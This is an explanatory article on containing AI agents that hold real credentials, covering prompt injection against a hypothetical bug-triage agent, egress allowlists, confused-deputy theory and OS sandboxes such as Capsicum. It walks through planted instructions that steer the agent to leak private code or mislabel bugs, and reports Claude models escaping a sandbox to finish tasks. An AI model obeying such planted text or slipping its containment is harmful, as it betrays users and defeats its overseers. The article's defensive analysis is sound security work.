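# Sandboxing and egress control for AI agents that hold legitimate credentials

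## Agents, credentials and containment

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, running code or using online services. It needs credentials to do much for its user. These are the passwords, API keys, cookies and access tokens that a service accepts as proof of permission. A model's behaviour is hard to predict, and strangers write some of the text it reads, so developers often confine an agent in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, processes, devices and network addresses the code inside can reach. Operating systems and web browsers have long used sandboxes to keep untrusted code away from resources it does not need. This approach is harder to apply to an agent with a valid login, because the agent needs access to the account it might damage.

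### How an agent acts

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) borrows the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A program around the model, called the runtime, puts the user's request, some standing instructions and a description of the available tools into a list of messages and passes the list to the model. The model can only produce text. If that text has the form of a tool call, with a tool's name and arguments, the runtime executes the call and adds the result to the list. The model then reads the longer list and produces the next step, and the loop continues until the model signals that the task is complete or a step limit is reached. In the paper's example, a user asks for next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet, and the agent calls a weather service, reads the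 result and writes the file.

The model only outputs requests for actions and the runtime carries them out, which gives a developer a natural place to check each action before it happens. The list of messages is a weaker point because it holds both the user's request and the web pages the agent fetches as text, and nothing reliably marks which text is an instruction and which is material to work on. All four agents that Pirch and colleagues examined mixed trusted and untrusted data in this way. Prompt injection exploits this mixing when text reaches the model as data, in a web page or a file, and the model follows it as an instruction.

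### Where the credentials come from

Agents sometimes get credentials that no one decided to give them. By default, an agent running on a person's own computer under their user account can read most of what their other programs can read. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, lists files that commonly contain working credentials, such as database passwords in environment files, plain-text git logins, access keys for the large cloud services, and tokens for package registries. A developer who gives an agent access to a project folder may also give it several of these credentials.

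Administrators issue other credentials on purpose. On the code-hosting service GitHub, an automated job can hold a token for the repository it works on. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that everything in such a job shares one trust domain by default, so tokens are in environment variables and configuration files that every process on the machine can see. An agent added to the job can see them too.

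Most people will encounter agents with credentials through connected accounts. According to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, the user picks an app, signs in to the account that already has the information, reviews the permissions requested and authorises them. This usually works through OAuth, a standard by which a service issues a token to an outside program. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes OAuth as the primary way of authorising agents under the Model Context Protocol, a common method of attaching tools to models. Users cannot always choose individual permissions. Someone who connects Google apps to ChatGPT can pick fewer apps but must approve every permission requested for the ones picked, according to OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts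 in ChatGPT*. ChatGPT's approval settings, which range from "always ask" to "allow all actions", control when the agent stops to ask but do not change its access.

Agents with this kind of access are now a consumer product. OpenAI launched personal agents called "dots" in September 2026, and CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* listed travel arrangements, budgeting and meetings among their tasks. By 2 December the company had extended them to Plus subscribers worldwide and switched them on by default for large organisations. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that detects a price cut on a television its user bought weeks earlier and, once the user approves, starts a refund request with the shop.

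Even the people writing the standards have not settled how much access such an agent should have. The familiar rule of least privilege gives a program no more permission than its task requires. Booth and colleagues ask how to apply this rule when the agent's required actions may not be fully predictable at deployment. Whether an agent should have its own identity or inherit its user's permissions is also unsettled. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* suggests the answer may be a blend of the two.

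### What a sandbox and an egress rule each restrict

A sandbox's file rules determine what the code inside can read and change. Egress control limits what may leave the sandbox over the network, and to which destinations. It commonly uses an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations with everything else refused. An egress proxy, a program outside the sandbox through which all outgoing traffic must pass, applies the list. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has both file and network limits. When a user turns the sandbox on, the operating system enforces them on the shell commands the agent runs and on every process those commands start. Anthropic notes in the documentation that the agent's own file tools and the connectors to outside services run outside the sandbox. A product described as "sandboxed" may therefore have parts that its sandbox doesn't cover.

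Limiting only file access or only network access gives little protection, as Anthropic's *Sandboxing* explains. With free network access, a compromised agent could send away the user's SSH keys, which open other machines. With free file access, it could tamper with the system to gain network access, for instance by changing a startup file that another program later runs with wider permissions. Exfiltration, which means moving data to a place where its owner did not want it to go, requires both reading the data and sending it. Blocking either step is enough to prevent exfiltration, provided the block holds.

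An egress rule of this sort filters traffic by address. The built-in proxy in Claude Code allows or blocks a request based on the hostname and does not decrypt the traffic. Anthropic's guide for developers warns that the agent can send data to any domain on the list, and the *Sandboxing* page adds that allowing a domain as broad as github.com can make exfiltration possible.

### Three sources of harm

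Anthropic sorts the risks by source. A user may direct the agent to do harm, either maliciously or by asking it to skip an annoying check or run a destructive command the user does not understand. The model may take a harmful action that nobody requested. Anthropic has seen Claude models "helpfully" escape a sandbox to finish a task. According to Anthropic, more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. An outsider may also attack, through prompt injection or conventional attacks on the software around the model.

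These causes overlap, since an outsider can also persuade a user to paste in harmful instructions. The main argument for containment, and a good one, is that a boundary in the environment applies regardless of the cause and can make a bad action impossible, while training and filtering only make it less likely. In Anthropic's example, nobody can exfiltrate a credential from a sandbox it never enters, whether the problem began with the user, the model or an attacker.

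A sandbox protects only the resources it keeps out of an agent's reach. The agent still needs access to whatever its task requires, and whether its use of that access is harmful can depend on what prompted it. For example, a refund request is helpful if the customer wanted it and fraudulent if a stranger's web page prompted it, but the request may be the same in both cases.

### An agent that triages bug reports

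Suppose a software firm keeps its product's source code in a private repository on a code host. Customers send bug reports through a support form, which files each one in the repository. An agent reads each new report, looks for the relevant code, installs the packages it needs, tries to reproduce the fault, then adds a label and a comment for the engineers. It runs in a sandbox that contains a copy of the code and nothing else of value. The egress proxy lets it reach three destinations: the code host, a package registry, and the model provider's API. Its token for the code host lets it read code and write labels and comments in all the firm's repositories, one of which is public.

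This arrangement is ordinary. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* includes a daily issue triage as a sample configuration. *GitInject* (2026), a study of prompt injection in automated software pipelines, describes agents that read reports from anonymous users while holding a repository token. It applies Willison's term "lethal trifecta" to these agents: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The triage agent needs all three to do its job.

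A fault report may contain instructions planted among its details. In the worst case, the model follows them, and the consequences depend on the actions they specify.

| The planted text asks the agent to | Result |
|---|---|
| Read the login keys in an engineer's home directory | The sandbox refuses, since those files lie outside it |
| Send the source code to a server that the outsider runs | The proxy refuses, since the server is not on the allowlist |
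| Fetch a program from an unlisted website and run it | The proxy refuses the download |
| Label a serious fault as a duplicate | The proxy passes the request and the code host accepts the token |
| Copy private code into a comment on the public repository | The proxy passes the request and the code host accepts the token |

The refusals are useful because they hold even if the outsider has complete control of the model's output. They would hold equally against a malicious library that the agent installed from the registry.

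A better-built sandbox would still let the last two requests through, because posting comments is the agent's job. A useful comment and a leaking one go to the same host, over the same encrypted connection, with the same valid token, so a proxy that checks only the host's name must allow both or block both. Blocking both would make the agent useless. Decrypting the traffic would help somewhat, because the proxy could then apply rules based on the type of request or the repository, but a rule that permits comments would still permit a leaking one. Such leaks are also hard to spot afterwards. Anthropic observes that when planted text has steered an agent into giving data away, the log shows "a successful, authorized API call". The agent is then an example of what computer scientists have long called a confused deputy, a program that is led to use its permissions on behalf of someone who lacks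 them.

In the last two rows, the leak is easier for a firm to prevent than the false label. A token for the private repository alone would have stopped the leak into the public one, so the leak was partly due to an overly broad token. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes the same mistake in a real deployment, where researchers at Noma Security got private data out of a GitHub agent that could read an organisation's private repositories and comment in public. A narrower token would not prevent the false label, because labelling is the agent's task and any token that lets it apply labels also lets it apply wrong ones. Keeping the token outside the sandbox would not help either, since the outsider doesn't need to steal a token that the agent will use for him. GitHub's designers assume that an agent will "abuse legitimate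 channels", and they note that an agent without any secrets could still flood a project's maintainers with pointless reports.

Reports can be filtered by author before the agent sees them. GitHub Next does this by ranking content according to its author's standing, but it treats all items in private repositories as approved. If a support form copied a stranger's words into a private repository, the filter would presumably approve them too.

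### What the evidence has to settle

No single kind of evidence shows both how far sandboxes and egress rules contain an agent that holds valid credentials and what reduces the harm it can still do with those credentials. Theory can establish what a whole class of mechanisms must miss, however well they are built. The record of operating systems and browsers shows how confinement holds up over decades against people trying to break it, and which protections developers adopt. Pirch and colleagues think the comparison with operating systems is close, with the model corresponding to an untrusted user and the runtime to the kernel, the core program that controls access to the machine. Browsers may be a closer precedent for credentials, since a web page's requests can carry the user's login cookies.

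Published designs show which threats developers thought worth defending against, but not whether the defences work. Controlled experiments can measure how often attacks succeed with and without a protection, on tasks and attacks that the researchers chose. Incident reports describe failures that nobody had thought to test for. They don't provide rates, because few people report attacks that a firewall blocked. Field measurements record which permissions people grant and how closely they watch their agents. How much of a design is in force in everyday use depends on both.

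## What theory says about confining a program

Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) named the problem of stopping a program from leaking its user's data. In the paper, a customer runs a program, called the service, that belongs to someone else. For example, a program that calculates income tax has to see the customer's income, and its owner might want to see it too. The customer can block the service from every file it doesn't need, but the service can still do its job badly or pass the customer's data to its owner. Lampson noted that bad work gives the customer wrong results to complain about, while a leak generally leaves no sign.

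Lampson wanted rules under which "any program, if confined, will be unable to leak data". The rules may stop some honest programs from working, but they must stop every dishonest one from leaking data. This requirement makes the problem hard, but it also makes the problem relevant to agents, because such rules don't depend on predicting what a model will do.

### Storage, legitimate and covert channels

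Lampson listed the escape routes he could think of and sorted them into three kinds. A storage channel is anything the system keeps that the service can write and an unconfined program can read, immediately or later. Examples include files and the system's record of which files are in use, which one program can change and another can check. A legitimate channel is meant to carry information out of the service, and Lampson's example is the bill. A covert channel is not intended to carry information at all. An example is the load the service puts on the machine, which other programs can detect as a slowdown.

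The system cannot block the bill, because the owner needs a copy to get paid. A dishonest service could choose the amount to encode information about the customer's data. Restricting the form of the bill limits how much it can convey. If the amount must be one of 1,024 permitted values, one bill carries at most ten bits. Lampson thought designers could reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits" this way, but that eliminating it would take stronger measures.

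Lampson's first rule for confinement is that the service must keep nothing between one call and the next. Otherwise, it could save a customer's data until the service's owner next ran it. If the service also follows a second rule, to call no other program, nothing can get out. Lampson named this second rule total isolation and rejected it as impractical, because even reading a file means calling the supervisor, the part of the operating system that handles requests from other programs.

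He replaced it with a rule he called transitivity, under which a confined program may call programs that the customer trusts, but any untrusted program it calls must also run confined. Trusting a program here means believing that it will neither leak the data nor help a confined program leak it. An egress allowlist is in effect a list of trusted programs, and few of the services on a typical list would meet this standard. The code host in the bug-triage example is partly in the business of publishing what authorised callers submit, so it will help a confined program leak data, however well it guards its own secrets. The firm also can't run the code host confined, as the rule requires for untrusted programs.

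Legitimate and covert channels need a further rule, masking, under which the caller determines everything that the service puts into them. This includes the bill, which works as it does with an industrial purchase order, where the vendor may refuse the job. Lampson admitted that letting the caller determine the bill sounds absurd. The vendor can publish its prices and a trusted intermediary can compute the bill from them, so that the service does not choose the amount. For covert channels, the supervisor must hold the service to the caller's specification, perhaps by slowing it down or adding pointless disk activity. The overhead can be high, and a caller who will tolerate some leakage may prefer to limit its rate.

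Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. Lecture slides from Purdue University summarise a 1975 reply by Steven Lipner, who concluded that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little effect on efficiency, but that closing covert channels seemed to reduce performance unreasonably. His optimism about legitimate channels suits a bill, whose contents follow a formula, but not free text. If the firm could compute the triage agent's comment in advance, it would not need the agent. Labels are easier to control because a label chosen from a list of eight carries at most three bits, although the agent can send up to three more with every report.

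### Access lists and capabilities

Lampson's rules assume that the system can control which resources a program reads, writes and calls. Two years earlier, *Protection* (Lampson, 1971) described that control as a table called the access matrix. Each row stands for a domain, which is a user, program or other context with its own permissions. Each column stands for a resource, and each cell lists what the domain may do with it. The matrix below is an invented example for a shared computer with a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run.

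| | Statistics file | Billing file | Customer's output file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | none | none | read, write |
| Compiler | write | write | none |
| Accounts office | none | read, write | none |

Most cells in a real matrix are empty, so systems don't store the whole table. Storing it by column gives each resource an access-control list. The billing file's list would name the compiler and the accounts office, with the rights of each. Storing it by row gives each domain a list of capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference that names a resource and grants specific rights to it. The term doesn't refer here to a model's abilities.

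Two computer scientists at MIT had worked out the row version in 1966 for machines shared by many users. Each computation had a numbered list of capabilities, and it used a segment of memory by giving the number of the matching entry. The entry listed the permitted operations, such as reading, writing or executing. A computation could start another one and grant it some of these capabilities in a weaker form, such as permission to run a procedure but not read it. It could never grant more than its own list allowed. Deriving a weaker permission from a stronger one is now called attenuation.

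The matrix does not specify who should have which permissions. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight principles for designing protection. One is least privilege, under which each program and user has only the privileges needed for the job. This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege.

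Another of the principles is complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The system therefore needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. Designers should be suspicious of shortcuts that reuse the result of an earlier check, because permissions may have changed since. Saltzer and Schroeder also gave the classic argument for allowlists. A mistake in a rule that grants access tends to refuse something it should permit, which people soon notice, whereas a mistake in a rule that excludes access tends to let something through, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

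Permissions can also change, so reading one cell of the matrix may not be enough to tell whether someone can reach a file. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the example of a user named O'Hara and a file X. To find out whether O'Hara could get at the file, one has to check whether he has access now, whether he can change the list of people who do, whether he can change who may change that list, and so on.

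In the matrix above, the customer has no permission to touch the billing file but can run the compiler, which can write to that file. Whether the customer can damage the billing records therefore depends on how the compiler behaves, which the matrix doesn't record. The customer's authority, meaning everything the customer can cause directly or through programs that act for them, may be much wider than the permissions in the customer's row.

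### The compiler and the billing file

Something like this happened in the late 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Norm Hardy told the story in *The Confused Deputy* in 1988 and called it "nearly true" because he had changed some inessential details.

The compiler was in a directory called SYSX. A user who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. Hardy's colleagues also had the compiler record statistics on which language features people used, in a file called STAT in the same directory, so they gave it a licence to write files in SYSX. The directory also held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL. A user who had learned that name gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open BILL for writing because the compiler had the licence, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

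Complete mediation would not have prevented this. The operating system checked the request, correctly identified the compiler as its source, and allowed it because the compiler had permission to write to BILL.

Hardy considered the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write output to another directory, but users had good reasons to put output elsewhere. It could refuse to write output to SYSX, but a user with proper access might want output there, and the directory did not have that name when the programmers wrote the code. It could refuse BILL by name, but there were other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler for each new one. The output code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when someone else later added the licence.

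Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. It had the permissions of whoever ran it, plus others granted by its licence. It was supposed to use the licence for statistics and the user's permissions for debugging output, but it could not specify which it was using, and the operating system granted a request if either source allowed it. Tymshare then added a system call that let a program "switch hats" by stating which of its two authorities it was using. Some programs soon needed more than two. By Hardy's last count, the rule for opening a file had grown to fourteen logical "and"s and "or"s.

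With capabilities, the compiler would hold one capability for STAT and use it to write the statistics. The user would pass it another for the debugging output. Neither file needs a name, because each capability both identifies a file and permits writing to it. A user without a capability for BILL could not make the compiler write to BILL. The ambiguity disappears because the person who chooses the file also supplies the permission to write to it.

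Hardy had a stake in capability-based systems, as senior architect at Key Logic, the company behind a capability-based operating system called KeyKOS. He said such systems were usually smaller than comparable systems built on access lists, but he gave no measurements. His diagnosis doesn't depend on that claim, since anyone can follow the steps of his reasoning.

The repair would partly help the triage agent. If the support form gave the agent, along with each report, a capability only to comment on that report, a planted sentence naming the public repository would have no effect, because naming a repository doesn't grant permission to use it. But an agent is worse placed than the compiler. The compiler had separate code for statistics and for debugging output, so its programmers knew at each point whose permission they meant to use. An agent's single list of messages has no such separation,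 so there may be no point in the program at which a developer could say for whom the agent is acting.

### Objections to capabilities

Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) argue in *Capability Myths Demolished* that access-list and capability systems differ in how programs use permissions and pass them on. An access matrix leaves out this difference, they argue, because it shows permissions at only one moment. They use the term "equivalence myth" for the view that the two systems are the same because an access list is a column of the matrix and a capability list is a row.

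One difference is what Miller and colleagues call ambient authority, which is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". When a Unix program opens a file, for example, it supplies a name, and the system grants or refuses the request based on the account the program runs under. With capabilities, the program must present the specific permission it wants to use. Miller and colleagues note that Unix file descriptors, the references a program receives when it opens a file, are already close to being capabilities. The later system Capsicum built on this resemblance.

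Critics had also argued that capability systems cannot confine anything, because permission might spread without limit if programs can hand capabilities to each other. W. E. Boebert made the most influential version of this argument in 1984. He considered a system with secret and public levels, in which secret-level programs may read public files but must not write to them, since that would leak secrets. Boebert pointed out that a public-level program could store its own permission to write a public file inside that file. A secret-level program could then read the permission and use it to write to the file.

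Miller and colleagues accept the reasoning but reject the premise it depends on, that a program that can read data from a file can also read capabilities from it. Nearly all capability systems keep data and capabilities separate, so permission to copy data across a boundary does not include permission to copy capabilities. In these systems, a program can pass a capability only to a program it already has a capability to reach. To give Bob access to Carol, for example, Alice needs access to both. Passing capabilities therefore can never connect two groups of programs that were not already connected. Anyone who wants to confine a program can start it with no connection to the outside.

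This guarantee covers only who can acquire permissions. It does not close Lampson's covert channels, and a program with a permitted connection to the outside can still send data over it.

The remaining objection was that nobody can take a capability back. Miller and colleagues concede that this is literally true but describe a way round it that dates from 1974. Alice creates a small program that forwards messages to Carol. She gives Bob a capability for this forwarder, rather than her capability for Carol, and keeps the control that switches it off. Bob can use the forwarder as if it were Carol. When Alice switches the forwarder off, Bob still holds his capability, but it no longer reaches Carol. The same is true for anyone he has passed it to.

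All three favoured capabilities, and Shapiro had built EROS, one of the systems in question. But they accept that the objections succeed in some cases. If a capability works like a key that anyone can copy, or is just a string of bits that travels like other data, its owner generally cannot control where it goes. Most of the credentials that agents hold are of this kind. An API key is a string of characters, and any program that can read it can write it into a file, a message or a comment. The service that issued the key can usually cancel it, but can't tell from the key alone who is using it. The reassuring results about confinement therefore apply to an agent's credentials only if something outside the agent holds the actual string and never gives it to the agent.

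### The right permission for a bad purpose

Hardy's story persuaded many people that capabilities prevent confused deputies. Miller and colleagues wrote more cautiously that removing ambient authority makes it possible for a program to avoid the problem but does not guarantee that it will. A deputy that holds several capabilities can still try each one until a request succeeds, and it is then no safer than Hardy's compiler with its licence.

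In 2016 Rajani, Garg and Rezk tested the claim mathematically in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. They defined a very small programming language in which code belonging to different parties runs in turn and each storage location has an owner. One version of the language checks permission when a program writes to a location. The other version, their model of capabilities, prevents a program from holding a reference to a location it may not write to.

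They also needed a definition of the attack, which nobody had written down formally before. Let F(a, r) be the content of location r after the program has run to the end with attacker's code a. The program is free of confused-deputy attacks if, for every a and every location r that the attacker would like to overwrite, at least one of these conditions holds:

- F(a, r) = F(b, r) for any other attacker's code b, so the attacker has no influence on r.
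- Some code running with only the attacker's permissions could have put F(a, r) into r, so the attacker had no need of a deputy.

The capability version prevents the attack in Hardy's example. An attacker who may not write to the billing file can't obtain a reference to it, and so can't pass one to the compiler. But Rajani and colleagues found other attacks that it does not stop. In the simplest, the deputy legitimately holds a capability for a protected location and copies a value supplied by the attacker into it. They compare this to a web server that passes a visitor's text into a database. In another, the deputy writes either 41 or 42, and the attacker controls only the yes-or-no setting that determines which.

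In these cases the deputy uses the right capability on the right resource, but the attacker influences what it writes there. The false label in the triage example is such an attack, so a narrower token would not prevent it. Rajani and colleagues found conditions under which capabilities prevent every confused-deputy attack, but under those conditions a trusted program can never hold a reference to anything the attacker wants to overwrite and could not write to directly. They say these restrictions make the language useless for almost all practical purposes.

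They proposed tracking where values come from instead. The system labels each value with the least trusted party that influenced it, and refuses to write a value to a location whose owner ranks above that label. A version with less overhead follows only direct copying. The full version also follows influence through decisions, so it catches the choice between 41 and 42. They proved that full tracking prevents every confused-deputy attack in their language, with no restrictions on the programs.

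Full tracking also blocks harmless programs. In the paper's ten short examples, it stopped all five attacks and two of the five harmless programs. The researchers picked the examples to illustrate differences, so the proportion means little, but erring toward blocking too much is typical. A rule based on who influenced a value cannot separate good influence from bad. The language is also tiny, and the definition covers unwanted writing but not leaks.

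Some outside influence is necessary. In Rajani and colleagues' version of the compiler story, the compiler itself writes the billing file, and a customer who submits a longer program gets a larger bill. This is a legitimate influence on a protected file. To allow it, they let a programmer mark code as endorsed, meaning that it accepts the outside influence on purpose, and the definition then excludes that code. One of their real-world examples of a confused deputy is cross-site request forgery, in which a web browser sends a user's cookies with a request that another site triggered. Browsers likewise have to permit many requests between sites.

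### Noninterference and its exceptions

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) proposed a broader definition of security, called noninterference, that tracks influence instead of access. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees.

Stated exactly, let w be any sequence of commands, each tagged with the user who gave it. Let see(u, w) be what user u sees after the system has carried out w from its starting state. Let purge(w, G) be the same sequence with every command from group G deleted. Then, in slightly simplified notation, group G does not interfere with group G′, written G :| G′, if and only if

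see(u, w) = see(u, purge(w, G)) for every sequence w and every user u in G′.

Suppose Ann creates a hidden file called "merger" and Bob then tries to create a file with the same name. If the system tells Bob that the name is taken, he sees something he would not have seen without Ann's command. This violates noninterference, even though Bob never opened Ann's file and no access list would have blocked either command. Noninterference covers every path from one group to the other, as long as the model includes that path in what users see. Goguen and Meseguer left out anything that users learn by means outside the modelled system, so a model without a clock cannot reveal a leak through timing.

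Perfect noninterference in both directions would amount to two separate computers, so useful systems need exceptions. Lampson's bill is one example. Any system that bills for its use lets the customer interfere with the owner, because the owner would see no bill if the customer's commands were deleted.

Goguen and Meseguer's definition allows for exceptions. A security policy is a list of noninterference statements, and it permits any influence that the list does not rule out. A statement can name particular commands, for example by requiring that Ann's group affect Bob's group only through a command called "publish". Deleting everything Ann's group did apart from "publish" must then make no difference to Bob's group. A statement can also be conditional, for example by requiring that a user have no influence through a command until someone entitled to pass on the permission has done so. A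 deliberate exception that releases secret information is now usually called declassification, though Goguen and Meseguer called it downgrading.

Many exceptions involve a go-between. For example, secret documents may influence a reviewer, who may influence the public, but the documents must not influence the public directly. Permitted influence is therefore not transitive. Goguen and Meseguer allowed for this, but defining it properly took further work. In the reading notes *Noninterference, transitivity, and channel-control security policies*, Reid describes a 1992 report from the research institute SRI International as the accepted extension of their idea to such policies.

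An exception can release more than its author intended. Saltzer and Schroeder mention a user who wants to let others see the average of the values in a file but not the values themselves. If a file holds ten salaries with an average of $50,000, and an eleventh person's salary raises the average to $51,000, the total has gone from $500,000 to $561,000. The two averages therefore reveal that the newcomer earns $61,000, even though both releases followed the rule. Goguen and Meseguer say that their approach does not deal with inferences of this kind.

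Noninterference can protect trusted data from outside influence as well as keep secrets. Rajani and colleagues proved that a system with this form of noninterference is also free of confused-deputy attacks as they define them. Applied strictly to the triage agent, it would require the labels to stay the same even if every customer's report were deleted. An agent that met this requirement would be secure but could not triage reports. Triage therefore has to be an exception to the requirement, and a proof that covers everything else does not show whether the agent performs triage honestly.

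Protecting secrecy causes a similar problem. Saltzer and Schroeder describe ADEPT, an early system that gave every output file the highest classification of any data the program had read. Under this rule, once an agent reads a single private file, everything it writes afterwards is labeled private, including a harmless reply to a customer. Someone must then decide which replies to release, and the protection is only as good as those decisions. Two recent agent designs, CaMeL and FIDES, use information-flow control, which checks such labels before data reaches an action or a recipient. They also have to make exceptions.

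### From proofs to working systems

The theorems in this field prove that a given attack is impossible if the system meets certain conditions. They are valuable because they cover attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Miller and colleagues cite a formal proof that a capability system can confine programs if it controls data passing and capability passing separately. A designer who relies on that proof has to get those two controls right but doesn't have to list every trick a program might try.

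Theory can't establish whether a given system meets the conditions. Goguen and Meseguer described four stages: finding out what security a community needs, expressing those needs formally, modelling the system, and proving that the model satisfies the requirement. They pointed out that only the last is purely mathematical. Somebody then has to verify that the running code matches the model, including details such as how the machine handles interrupts. For an agent, the early stages may be the hardest, because its users would have to say in advance which influences they want it to accept from the text it reads.

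Saltzer and Schroeder gave a general reason for the gap. A secure system must prevent all unauthorised use, and proving that it does requires showing that every possible threat has been anticipated. They warned that concentrating on mechanisms that are logically impossible to defeat may create false confidence in the system as a whole, and they offered their own principles as warnings, not absolute rules. The record by 1975 justified their caution, since testers had tried to break into many general-purpose systems and had shown in every case that a user could write a program to obtain information without authorisation.

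## Sandboxes in operating systems

The shared systems that Saltzer and Schroeder wrote about had to keep one user away from another user's files. But an agent's code usually runs on behalf of the same person whose files need protection. In *A Comparison of Unix Sandboxing Techniques*, Anderson (2017) argues that today's users need things traditional Unix permissions don't provide, such as a way to share a single contact with a program.

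Suppose the firm runs its triage agent on an engineer's laptop, and the agent installs a package that contains a malicious library. The library tries to read the engineer's SSH key and connect to an outsider's server. A program can reach a disk or a network only by making a system call to the kernel. An operating system can therefore contain the library by restricting what those calls do, or by having something other than the main kernel handle them.

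### Boundaries inside a shared kernel

User permissions are the weakest boundary. The kernel lets the library read the key because the library runs under the account that owns the key. It also allows the connection, because a remote server has no owner for the kernel to check. The engineer therefore has to trust every program they run, as well as the kernel. A separate account for the agent would protect the key, but the library could still reach the server.

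A Linux namespace gives a process its own view of a resource, such as the file tree or the network interfaces. If the agent's file tree leaves out the engineer's home directory, the library can't find the files stored there. If the agent's network namespace has no outside interface, the connection fails. But Krzyzanowski (2020) notes in *Application Sandboxing* that namespaces can't control which files a program opens in the tree it sees, or how it uses a network it has. The triage agent needs network access to reach the package registry, and a namespace alone would then let the library reach the outsider as well.

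Seccomp, another Linux feature, filters system calls. A developer attaches a filter to a process, and the filter also applies to its child processes. The filter checks each call's number and the values passed with it, then allows the call, returns an error or kills the process. It can't read the memory that those values point to, which is where programs put file names and network addresses. A filter can therefore stop the library from opening any file or creating any network connection, but it can't block access to only the SSH key or the outsider's server.

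This restriction exists because the program could change a file name after the filter read it and before the kernel used it. Krzyzanowski describes this weakness in Janus, a research system from Berkeley in which a monitor outside the kernel had to approve each call. The monitor also had to track the program's open files and current directory itself, without receiving any information about whether the calls it approved had succeeded.

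Landlock, added to Linux in 2021, lets an ordinary program limit its own file access, and that of any program it starts, to the folders it lists. If the runtime limited itself to the project folder before starting the agent's code, the kernel would block that code from reading the key. Landlock's network rules, added in 2024, filter by port number, so a rule that permits encrypted web traffic also permits it to the outsider's server.

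Apple's counterpart on macOS is Seatbelt. A developer writes a policy, a library function converts it to a compact form, and the kernel checks it whenever the program makes a relevant call. Policies can match file names against patterns, so the kernel can block access to the SSH key by name, and they can also deny network access. The user has to trust the macOS kernel and whoever wrote the policy. *Capsicum* (Watson, Anderson and colleagues, 2010) points out that developers write the policy separately from the program, and that inconsistencies between the two can lead to vulnerabilities.

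A Linux container combines namespaces, a separate file tree, seccomp, and limits on memory and processor time. The library can't find the key unless someone has made the home directory available inside the container. But a typical container has a route to the internet, so the connection succeeds unless a rule outside the container blocks it.

*Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes seccomp, Linux's system call filter, as the most important security boundary in a container. The filter is hard to tighten because blocking more calls makes a container safer but breaks more software. A trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls, while a typical Ubuntu Linux installation needed 224 to run without problems. The calls that the filter permits still go to the host's kernel, so a kernel bug can defeat the container's isolation.

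### Capsicum

All these mechanisms start with a program that can request any resource and then restrict what it gets. Capsicum, which Watson and colleagues built for the Unix-like system FreeBSD, instead lets a program use only the resources it already holds a reference to.

A program enters capability mode with a single system call, and neither it nor any program it starts can leave. The kernel then refuses requests that identify a resource by a system-wide name, such as a file path, process number or network address. In this mode, the library could not open the SSH key by its path or connect to the outsider's server by its address. The mode is practical because a program that holds a reference to a folder can still open files inside that folder by name.

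Capsicum's capabilities are Unix file descriptors with narrower rights. A program with an ordinary read-only descriptor may still be able to change the file's permissions. Each capability wraps a descriptor and lists which of about 60 operations it allows. A program can derive a new capability from an old one only with the same rights or fewer, which is called attenuation. The kernel checks these rights in the function that converts a descriptor number into a file, and the compiler helps find code that skips the check.

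Watson and colleagues converted four programs to show how much work this takes. The simplest was tcpdump, which displays network traffic and has a long history of security flaws in the code that interprets that traffic. They added two lines that put the program into capability mode just before it starts reading packets. They then found that it still had full use of the terminal, including the user's keystrokes, and added a few more lines to limit that. The change had also broken its lookup of computer names, because a standard library didn't open a settings file until the first lookup. They fixed this by sending lookups to a separate local service. The developers of dhclient, which obtains a computer's network address, had already split it into parts, and a similar two-line change strengthened it.

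Sandboxing the file compressor gzip took 409 new lines, about 16% of its code. One part of the program opens the files and passes two capabilities, one for the input and one for the output, to a sandboxed part. At first the new version ran faster than the old one because the researchers had forgotten to pass on the compression level, a mistake no compiler would have caught.

The fourth program was the web browser Chromium, which on other systems already used five different sandboxes. Watson and colleagues compared the code that each one needed and the gaps it left:

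| System and mechanism | Lines of code | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Windows, access-control lists | 22,350 | May still reach any server on the internet |
| Linux, separate file tree | 605 | Network access unrestricted |
| macOS, Seatbelt | 560 | Broad rights, with some resources all or nothing |
| Linux, SELinux (rules set by an administrator) | 200 | All sandboxes share one set of broad rights |
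| Linux, early seccomp | 11,301 | Can read any file the user can |
| FreeBSD, Capsicum | 100 | Depends on how well developers divide the program |

Capsicum's own designers made the comparison, and it counts lines of code, which measure programming effort better than safety. Capsicum also benefited because Chromium's developers had already separated the risky code. The seccomp row is also out of date. It describes seccomp in 2010, when it allowed a process to do little more than read, write and exit, so Chromium's developers had to build an elaborate helper to do everything else.

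The overhead was small. Using a file through a capability added about 0.06 microseconds to an operation, or 4% to 10% in tests. Entering capability mode took 1.2 microseconds, and creating a new sandboxed process took about 1.5 milliseconds. Sandboxing gzip added 2.4 milliseconds each time it started, which was negligible for files larger than half a megabyte.

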